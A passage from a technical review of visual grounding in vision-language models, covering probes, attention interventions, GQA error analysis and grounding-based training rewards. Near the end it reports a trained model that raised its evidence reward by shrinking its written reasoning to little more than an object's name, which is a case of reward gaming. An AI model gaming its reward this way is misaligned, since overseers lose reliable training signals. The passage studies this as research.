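| PaliGemma-10B | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

Lietzow and colleagues point out that with the first set of heads, the effects on "here" answers are smaller than those on "usually" answers. But with the second set, "here" answers changed more often than "usually" answers in three of the five models, so reporting the color in the picture also depends on particular heads, at least in some models. They also note that the first comparison may partly reflect how the model processes the two questions, not only a conflict between image and memory.

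The two papers study different settings, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether answers usually follow the image or the prior. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* tries to explain answers that follow the prior when the question is about the picture, though every model followed the image more often. Lietzow and colleagues study questions that ask for the prior. Their main result doesn't show whether the same heads cause a model to call a blue banana yellow, because they analyzed only images for which the model had answered both questions correctly. Disabling the heads when the model makes this error would test that. If the answer changed from "yellow" to "blue", the override would be the likely cause.

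### What a probe can read and the model can't

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation. A probe has help that the model lacks. The attribute probe in *Encoded but Unused* is given the object's box and the words to compare, and it is trained on labeled examples to combine evidence from all layers. The model has to find the cart, identify that the question is about color, and turn the right part of the hidden state into a word.

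Answers read directly from a vision encoder can also be more accurate than the VLM's own. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with their encoders on tasks such as deciding which of four marked points in one photograph matches a point in another. Comparing the DINOv2 encoder's vectors for the image patches gave the right answer 82% of the time, but the VLM built on that encoder scored 17%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The direct comparison also kept working on states from most layers of the language model. However, it had an easier task, because it was given the positions of the five points, while the VLM had to find them and match them to their letters.

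Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned parts of the VLM separately, with the same number of trainable parameters each time. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connector, so a retrained language model could do better with the encoder's existing output. This supports the view that the language model was the bottleneck, though it only shows what the model could use after fine-tuning.

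Evidence at the answer position is closer to being used than evidence in the visual tokens, because the model has already moved it to where the answer is produced. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) probed the last token of the prompt on counting questions where the image contradicts a familiar number. When Qwen models wrongly gave the familiar number, a probe assigned the true count a probability above 50% in at least one middle layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. Later layers increasingly favored the familiar number. Counting a success at any of several layers makes it more likely that some successes are due to chance, although the paper included only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out examples.

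*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that probes could often identify the items that belong to a correct solution. It explicitly declines to treat this as evidence that the model had solved the task internally, so it then uses patching.

### Intervening on the errors

One way to connect a probe to the model's behavior is to remove what the probe reads. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this test for text models. In the simplest case, the probe reads a property along a single direction $w$ in a hidden state $h$, and researchers erase that direction:

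$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

If erasing a direction from the hidden state lowers performance, the model probably used something along that direction. *Amnesic Probing* found that properties that were easy to decode weren't always important to the model's predictions. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) notes that unchanged performance doesn't show that the model ignores the property, because the hidden state may hold other copies of it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that erasure can also leave traces of the property or damage other properties.

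Removing evidence also can't confirm a utilization failure. If the model encoded the cart's gold color but ignored it, erasing the color should leave the answer "silver" unchanged. The answer would also stay the same if the tokens never encoded the color, so low grounding strength on a wrong answer is consistent with both kinds of failure. To tell them apart, researchers have to increase the influence of the existing evidence and check whether the answer becomes correct.

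Veikherman and colleagues did this by increasing attention to the object. In every layer and head, they added 2 to the scores between the question's tokens and the object's visual tokens. This multiplies the object's weight by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. A share of 5% becomes

$$\frac{7.4 \times 0.05}{7.4 \times 0.05 + 0.95} \approx 0.28.$$

This intervention is a better test than highlighting the image because it leaves the visual tokens unchanged. It can only increase how much information the question's tokens take from the object's tokens, so it can't add evidence about the color.

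Strengthening attention corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it hadn't. This supports the probe, since the errors it identified were corrected about twice as often. But three quarters of them remained. The probe had classified 84% of LLaVA's errors as utilization failures. If the 25.2% rate applies to LLaVA, the utilization failures that the intervention corrected make up about 21% of all its errors.

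Even the 21% may overstate how often the model had evidence it could use. The 12% correction rate where the probe found nothing may partly reflect evidence the probe missed. It may also reflect chance, because a strong disturbance may sometimes change a wrong answer to the right one, which is fairly easy when the question lists only five shapes. If chance explained all of the 12% and the same rate applied to the other errors, the real effect would be about 13 percentage points, or 11% of LLaVA's errors. The model may also have been closer to the right answer on errors with detected evidence, so any disturbance could correct them more easily. Increasing attention to an unrelated region of the same size would show how much of the effect is specific to the object.

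The evidence may have been usable even where errors remained, because the intervention is crude. It applies the same increase everywhere, and stronger increases do more damage. At the strength Veikherman and colleagues chose, 4.7% of previously correct answers became wrong, and this rose to 10% at the next strength they tried. More attention to the object also may not help if the color had already reached the answer position and was overridden there by the language prior, as the counting results suggest can happen.

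*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* tried to strengthen the image's influence in a different way. It calculated the average difference between hidden states for altered and ordinary images, and added this difference to every token while the model answered new questions. A second version adjusted selected features of the hidden states. The better version for each model, at its best layer, had these effects on 293 questions:

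| Model | Errors before (approximate) | Corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 48 | 14 | 3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34 | 11 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41 | 6 | 0 |

The method corrected between 15% and 32% of errors, close to what Veikherman and colleagues found by increasing attention, though choosing the best layer makes these figures somewhat optimistic. Unlike increased attention, this method adds a vector to the visual tokens. But the vector is an average over objects with many different colors, so it can't contain the answer "blue" for one particular banana. When the model changes from "yellow" to "blue", the specific color probably comes from the image. The method worked best in early layers. In InternVL2, it had almost no effect at the layer where the image's answer usually overtakes the prior's.

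For a convincing test of the cart example, researchers would increase the model's attention to the cart's tokens and check whether its answer changes from "silver" to "golden". The same increase on another object of similar size should not change the answer. Researchers would also need to repeat the test on a picture in which the cart is silver. If the answer changed to "golden" there too, the intervention would be favoring that word regardless of what the cart's tokens encode.

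## What grounding strength says about whether the answer is right

If a VLM's errors come from failing to use the referenced object, erasing the object should have a larger effect on the questions the model gets right. Gupta and colleagues tested this by comparing the GQA questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly with those it answered incorrectly. Grounding strength was clearly higher for correct answers in only one of the seven operations.

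Grounding strength can't be used to detect errors in everyday use, because it measures the fall in the correct answer's log-probability. Calculating it requires knowing the correct answer, which is already enough to check whether the model was right.

### Right and wrong answers on GQA

The table gives the average grounding strength for each group. A positive Cohen's d means that right answers had the higher average.

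| Operation | Accuracy | Strength, right answers | Strength, wrong answers | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| select | 60.4% | 0.975 | 0.489 | +0.75 |
| relate | 44.8% | 0.894 | 1.116 | −0.17 |
| verify | 86.4% | 1.134 | 0.995 | +0.12 |
| query | 67.4% | 0.918 | 0.759 | +0.15 |
| exist | 82.5% | 1.147 | 0.775 | +0.30 |
| choose | 89.4% | 0.310 | 0.281 | +0.08 |
| filter | 90.0% | 0.214 | 0.217 | −0.01 |

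For select, erasing the object divided the correct answer's probability by about 2.65 when the model was right and by 1.63 when it was wrong, but the two groups overlap. If the strengths are normally distributed, a random right answer has a higher grounding strength than a random wrong one about 70% of the time.

For relate questions the order is reversed, but a random wrong answer has higher grounding strength than a random right one only about 55% of the time. With 224 right answers and 276 wrong ones, the usual 95% confidence interval for d runs from about −0.35 to +0.01, which includes zero. Gupta and colleagues report p = 0.016 even after correcting for multiple tests, so they presumably used another kind of test, perhaps one that compares ranks. A difference can be statistically significant and still be little help in predicting whether the model got a particular question right.

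They treat the other five operations as showing no difference, but there is too little data to establish that. Qwen answered so many verify, choose and filter questions correctly that only 50 to 68 wrong answers remain for each, so the margin of error on d is 0.26 to 0.29. An effect as small as the one for relate could easily be missed in these three operations. For query, d is +0.15, almost as far from zero as relate's −0.17.

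The knockouts give a different pattern:

| Operation | Attention to object blocked: right | Wrong | d | Answer position's MLP zeroed: right | Wrong | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| select | 0.074 | 0.104 | −0.19 | 1.104 | 1.439 | −0.80 |
| relate | 0.164 | 0.298 | −0.32 | 1.438 | 1.543 | −0.17 |
| verify | 0.050 | 0.045 | +0.05 | 0.956 | 1.197 | −0.71 |
| query | 0.224 | 0.234 | −0.02 | 1.965 | 1.739 | +0.33 |
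| exist | 0.043 | 0.060 | −0.15 | 0.822 | 0.906 | −0.27 |
| choose | 0.190 | 0.176 | +0.10 | 1.744 | 1.830 | −0.13 |
| filter | 0.139 | 0.145 | +0.07 | 1.438 | 1.464 | −0.06 |

The sign of the +0.07 effect for the filter operation doesn't match its two averages, but the effect is negligible either way. For six of the seven operations, zeroing the MLP hurt the correct answer more when the model answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

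### Four proposed failure modes

Gupta and colleagues infer four failure modes from these results. They assign select to *grounding failure*, in which the model never relies on the object. They assign relate to *reasoning failure*, in which the model keeps using the object when it should be working out the relation, a pattern they call over-grounding. Verify, query and exist fall under *attribute extraction failure*, in which the model uses the object but doesn't turn what it found into the right answer. Choose and filter fall under *language-prior dominance*, in which the model answers mostly from the text.

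The first diagnosis assumes that low strength on a wrong answer means the model relies little on the object. In one of the failed select questions, "Does the helmet have a different color than the seat?", the model answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no". Suppose the model misread the helmet's color and gave "no" a probability of 0.10. If erasing the helmet reduces the model to guessing, "no" rises to 0.50, and the grounding strength is about zero. If the model had read the color correctly and given "no" 0.90, the same erasure would have lowered it to 0.50, for a strength of 0.59. The model depends on the helmet in both cases, but the score measures only dependence that favors the correct answer. Low strength on wrong select answers could therefore come from misreading the object as well as from ignoring it.

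The average for wrong answers to select questions is 0.489, which is higher than the average for right answers to choose and filter questions. Differences in object size could also contribute.

The case for over-grounding is even weaker. Gupta and colleagues say that on relate questions, access to the correct visual information harms the model's performance. But when the model answered these questions wrongly, erasing the object's tokens at the most sensitive layer cut the correct answer's probability by about two thirds, which means the tokens were supporting that answer. In one example, the model answered "water" to "Where is the girl?" when the correct answer was "beach". Erasing the beach's tokens would show harm if it made "beach" more likely or changed the reply from "water" to "beach".

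A property of log-probability could produce the reversed order by itself. If $p$ is the correct answer's probability and $z$ its logit, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p,$$

so the same loss of evidence has a larger effect when the correct answer starts out unlikely, as it usually does when the model is wrong. Suppose an intervention costs the correct answer 1 logit against a single alternative. A probability of 0.90 falls to 0.77, which is a drop of 0.16 in log-probability. A probability of 0.20 falls to 0.08, a drop of 0.87. This could explain why wrong answers seem more sensitive to so many of the knockouts. Comparing right and wrong answers by the change in logit difference would remove most of the problem. It can't explain the select result, which goes in the opposite direction.

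The stronger evidence for relate comes from blocking the answer position's attention to the object (d = −0.32). The effect is concentrated in layers 28 to 35 and peaked at layer 33 in two independent runs. The model seems to read the object late in the network more often, or with more effect, on questions it gets wrong. This could be over-grounding or a late, unsuccessful use of the right evidence.

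The label "attribute extraction" covers operations with opposite results. For verify, zeroing the MLP at the answer position hurt the correct answer more when the model was wrong (−0.71), but for query it did so more when the model was right (+0.33). Gupta and colleagues suggest that, for query, the MLP never received a representation from which it could extract the attribute, which would place the fault before extraction. For exist, zeroing the MLP at the object's own positions had a larger effect (−0.66) than at the answer position (−0.27), and they conclude that these failures have no single dominant mechanism. The label is best understood as describing what the three operations share under erasure, which is high grounding strength whether the model is right or wrong.

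They also tested whether the results reflect visual processing. They paired questions about the same image that differ in one important word, and trained a probe to tell the two versions apart from the model's hidden states. The probe was more accurate on pairs where the model's answer had changed, by 0.34 for verify, 0.24 for relate and 0.23 for exist, but only by 0.06 for select and query and 0.03 for filter. They required a gap above 0.05. Because the image is the same in both versions, the probe is detecting the effect of the changed word. A model that did not use the image could also change its answer when the question changes, and its hidden states would then differ more. The gap is therefore weak evidence of visual processing, and it is smallest for select, query and filter, where such evidence would be most useful.

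### Whether the results hold elsewhere

When Gupta and colleagues replaced the object's tokens with zeros instead of the image's average, the difference in grounding strength between right and wrong answers remained significant for relate (0.35) and negligible for filter (0.12). It was also significant for exist (0.39), although they describe the original exist result as not significant. Choose had shown no difference before, but now showed a difference of 0.43 (p = 0.04). These are absolute values, so they don't show whether wrong relate answers again had the higher strength. There is no zero-vector result for select, verify or query, so the select effect, the largest difference from erasure on GQA, was measured with only one replacement value.

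Neither the select effect nor the relate effect appeared in LLaVA-1.5-7B under any of the three interventions. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to LLaVA's less distinct object tokens. This is plausible, but the two effects could instead be peculiar to Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Only the MLP effects at the answer position for query (+0.48) and exist (−0.60) carried over. Those effects aren't specific to the object, so they don't show that grounding strength is related to correctness in LLaVA.

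The other test used VSR (Visual Spatial Reasoning), a benchmark of statements such as "The cat is behind the laptop" that the model must judge true or false. Each of its 2,195 test items involves a single relation between two named objects, while GQA's relate questions usually combine several steps. The table gives Cohen's d between right and wrong answers, with asterisks for the effects that the paper marks as significant:

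| Type of relation | Object erased | Attention to object blocked | MLP zeroed at object's positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projective | −0.35* | −0.13 | −0.60* |
| Topological | −0.08* | +0.01 | −0.81* |
| Directional | +0.14 | +0.45* | −0.61* |
| Adjacency | −0.23* | +0.10* | −0.30 |
| Proximity | −0.07 | +0.04 | −0.72* |
| Orientation | −0.33 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Unallocated | +0.83* | +0.49* | −0.31 |

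Erasing the object usually mattered more when the answer was wrong, as it did for "relate" questions. The effect is clearest for projective relations, such as "behind", and absent or reversed for other relations. These are yes/no judgments, so the yes/no format alone doesn't explain why "select" questions showed the opposite pattern. The significance marks call for some caution, because an effect of 0.08 would need more than 2,000 questions to be significant in an ordinary t-test, and topological relations are only one of seven categories.

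The late attention effect did not recur on VSR. Where blocking attention made a significant difference there, it mattered more for correct answers. Gupta and colleagues conclude that single-step spatial errors arise when the model encodes the objects, and multi-step errors arise when it reads them later. But VSR and GQA also differ in question format and answers, so the number of steps may not be what causes the different results. Comparing GQA relate questions that have few steps with those that have many would separate these explanations.

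### Low dependence on the box is not independence from the image

Choose and filter questions combine high accuracy with low grounding strength, which fits the idea that the model answers from language priors. To test it, Gupta and colleagues replaced the images with solid gray or random noise and measured how much of the original accuracy remained:

| Operation | Original accuracy | Share kept | Resulting accuracy |
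|---|---|---|---|
| filter | 90.0% | 66.4% | 60% |
| choose | 89.4% | 51.1% | 46% |
| verify | 86.4% | 43.3% | 37% |
| relate | 44.8% | 32.0% | 14% |

The share of its original accuracy that the model keeps without a useful image depends on how easy the answer is to guess. This complicates their use of the larger shares for filter and choose questions as independent support for language-prior dominance. A choose question offers two options, so random guessing would get 50% right and keep 56% of the original accuracy. The model kept 51.1%, which is no better than guessing, so nearly all of its above-chance success on these questions must have come from the image.

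Language priors are a more plausible explanation for the filter results. If most filter questions also have two likely answers, as in "Is the bottle that is made of glass open or closed?", 60% accuracy is 10 points above chance, while accuracy with the real image is 40 points above. The wording would account for about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing, and for more if many filter questions have a wider range of answers. Gupta and colleagues say that neither operation is entirely independent of the image.

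Some of the evidence for choose questions may lie outside the erased boxes, as Cui and colleagues found for the order of objects, or the log-probability may be saturated. Erasing all the visual tokens at the same layers would help distinguish these cases from a true language prior, which should remain after the erasure.

### Across questions and across models

Grounding strength concerns the correct answer, so it is useful to compare it with measures based on the model's own answer. Reich and Schultz used one such measure, FPVG, which checks how the model's answer changes when it gets only the relevant or only the irrelevant objects. Their published shares give the following accuracies for the older model UpDn. *Out-of-distribution* tests have questions or answers that differ systematically from the training data.

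| Test | Accuracy when well grounded | Accuracy when badly grounded |
|---|---|---|
| GQA-CP-large, like the training data | 77% | 61% |
| GQA-CP-large, out-of-distribution | 64% | 39% |
| VQA-HAT-CP, like the training data | 56% | 61% |
| VQA-HAT-CP, out-of-distribution | 45% | 46% |
| GQA-AUG, out-of-distribution | 46% | 5% |

On GQA-CP-large, well-grounded answers were right more often, especially when the common answers had changed. On VQA-HAT-CP, where people marked the relevant regions by uncovering parts of a blurred image, grounding made almost no difference. Reich and Schultz built GQA-AUG so that a model could hardly answer correctly without the object. For a question whose answer was "cat", for example, they changed the detected cat's features to those of a dog or a bird and left the rest of the scene and the question unchanged. On this test, badly grounded answers were almost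 always wrong. Grounding therefore predicts correctness better on tests where a model can answer fewer of the questions without the object.

Reich and Schultz argue that a correct answer in an ideal test requires both grounding and sound reasoning. A model that uses the object but reasons badly will still answer incorrectly, so better grounding need not raise accuracy.

These comparisons are between different questions put to one model, so they don't show whether better-grounded *models* are more accurate. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) compared both answers and models, and got very different results. They estimated which objects a model had relied on and compared them with the objects people had marked as important. Across about 4 million answers to questions about synthetic scenes, accuracy was about 90% when the two sets of objects agreed closely and about 12.5% when they agreed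 poorly. This held only when the estimate was faithful, meaning that keeping or removing the supposedly important objects affected the model's confidence as expected. Across models, however, the correlation between average agreement and accuracy was only 0.14.

They also tested whether grounding measures help predict a model's out-of-distribution accuracy. Across about 100 versions of UpDn, ordinary accuracy alone predicted it with a correlation of 0.863. Adding three grounding measures, such as accuracy with only the important objects, gave 0.852 on models held out from the fit. A model's average confidence was more useful, raising the correlation to 0.907.

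Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They tested eight models, from a small 2022 system to GPT-4o, on questions about videos, navigation through buildings and household instructions. Each model wrote out its reasoning, and software such as object detectors checked the visual claims in it. The share of confirmed claims, called the *step grounding rate*, correlated at 0.83 with how well the models maintained their accuracy on out-of-distribution versions of the tasks.

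This rate measures whether what a model writes is true of the image. It doesn't measure whether the answer depends on what the model wrote or on any particular region of the image, so the result can't be applied to grounding strength. The 24 data points also come from only eight models, each counted once for each of three benchmarks.

More seriously, the step grounding rate is almost impossible to separate from general ability in this sample. On all three benchmarks, the eight models rank in the same order by accuracy as by grounding rate. On the video benchmark, the published accuracies and grounding rates correlate at 0.99, and ordinary accuracy predicts the out-of-distribution loss about as well (0.98) as the grounding rate does (0.99).

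Rahman and colleagues report that the grounding rate still predicts robustness after they control for accuracy, with a partial correlation of 0.68. They also say that among models within one percentage point in accuracy, the one with the higher grounding rate always lost less accuracy, but their own table has exceptions. InternVL2-7B is within a point of Video-LLaVA on all three benchmarks and has the higher grounding rate on each, yet it lost slightly more accuracy every time (for example, 8.9 points against 8.6 on the videos). Better models seem to describe images more truthfully and to be more robust, but results from eight models can't show that one causes the other.

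### Training models to depend on the evidence

A more direct test is to train a model to use the evidence and see whether its accuracy improves. Two early methods, HINT and SCR, trained UpDn to be more sensitive to the image regions people considered relevant. They raised its accuracy by 8 to 9 points on VQA-CPv2, a benchmark whose common answers differ between training and test questions.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions:

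| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn without either method) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed during training | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Training on irrelevant or random regions worked just as well. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods helped by reducing the model's bias toward answers that were common in training, which improves accuracy on a test where those answers are no longer common. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%, and test accuracy also fell on VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and test. A model trained with a simple penalty that pushed all answer scores toward zero, using no information about regions, reached 48.9% on VQA-CPv2. Even with training on the relevant regions, only 30% of HINT's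 correct answers and 20% of SCR's were properly grounded by the paper's measure.

Ying and colleagues showed that annotations of relevant objects can improve accuracy. Their method trains a model to answer correctly from the important objects alone, to be uncertain when it has only unimportant ones, and to ignore changes to the unimportant ones. On a sample of GQA, it raised UpDn's accuracy by only about 3 points, from 51.8% to 54.8%, and from 31.8% to 34.9% out-of-distribution. With random annotations, accuracy fell below UpDn's original accuracy on both tests, so the gain depended on annotating the right regions.

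Better grounding can raise accuracy much more on a test that requires grounding. Reich and Schultz retrained UpDn on inputs corrected so that the relevant objects were always present and accurate. On GQA-AUG, the share of well-grounded answers rose from 27% to 66%, and accuracy rose from 16% to 64%. On the original versions of the same questions, the well-grounded share rose from 34% to 43%, but accuracy rose only from 40.1% to 41.7%. Corrected inputs may also improve a model in other ways, so some of the gain may not come from grounding.

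For current VLMs, the most relevant evidence is *Evidence-RL*, which rewards a model when its answer depends more on the relevant region than on other regions of the same size. The training samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. With $R_{\text{ans}}$ for the correctness score and $m$ for the evidence margin, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{ans}} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\right) + 0.1\,m.$$

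In one example, two sampled answers both gave the correct count of 4, but one had relied on the usual number of wheels on a car. That answer received a reward of 0.11, while the answer based on the image received 0.78.

The paper compared this reward with a reward for correctness alone, using the same model (Qwen3.5-9B), training questions and number of steps:

| Benchmark | Before training | Correctness only | Correctness and evidence |
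|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench | 80.8 | 89.9 | 93.9 |
| SpatialEval | 52.7 | 40.5 | 54.4 |
| HallusionBench | 47.2 | 57.9 | 78.1 |
| VLMsAreBlind | 46.4 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| FREAK | 10.0 | 18.7 | 23.1 |
| MathVista | 80.0 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| MMBench | 88.0 | 79.4 | 88.6 |
| MMMU | 66.2 | 36.0 | 75.7 |
| ScienceQA | 90.8 | 82.2 | 93.6 |
| Average | 62.5 | 61.2 | 73.8 |

The model trained with the evidence reward scored 12.6 points higher on average than the control, which was trained only for correctness and had become slightly worse than the untrained model. The control's scores fell on five benchmarks, including a 30-point drop on MMMU, a set of college-level questions. Those losses account for nearly 60% of the 12.6-point lead, so much of the benefit came from avoiding the damage done by correctness-only training. On VLMsAreBlind, a test of simple visual perception, both rewards produced nearly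 the same large gain. The clearest sign of an added benefit is on HallusionBench, where the control improved by 11 points and the evidence-reward model by 31.

The comparison also does not show why the evidence reward works. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. In one of the paper's diagnostics, this happened in 95% of groups with the correctness reward and about 4% with the evidence reward. Any additional score that varies between answers might provide some of the same benefit, as random regions did for HINT and SCR. *Evidence-RL* used random boxes to check the margin, which fell almost to zero, but the equivalent of the test by Shrestha and colleagues would be to train with random boxes. On three other models, average accuracy was 1.3 to 5.9 points higher than in the untrained versions.

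Greater dependence on the image can also lower a model's score. Some ScienceQA questions come with a blank image. One of them asks whether a cement truck has a mass of 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The untrained model answered correctly from general knowledge, but the model trained with the evidence reward replied that it couldn't determine the answer from the image, which counted as wrong.

Rewarding models for signs of grounding other than causal use has had mixed results. Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026), in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, rewarded two models for attending to the parts of physics diagrams that aren't white background. Adding this to a reward for correct answers changed accuracy from 8.5% to 9.7% in Molmo 2 and from 18.3% to 17.1% in Gemma 4, both within the variation between training runs. It didn't help without the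 reward for correct answers. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) rewarded models for drawing accurate boxes while reasoning, which raised average accuracy on all six of its benchmarks, with larger gains on spatial questions than on counting. Rewarding accurate points instead of boxes produced no clear gain.

A model can also raise its evidence margin without becoming more accurate. In a second version of *Evidence-RL*, the margin covered the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. This version earned higher rewards during training, but its average gain on the benchmarks was slightly smaller (10.6 points, compared with 11.3). Its reasoning on counting questions shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 for the standard version. The model apparently learned to write little more than the object's name, because those words depend most on the object's region.
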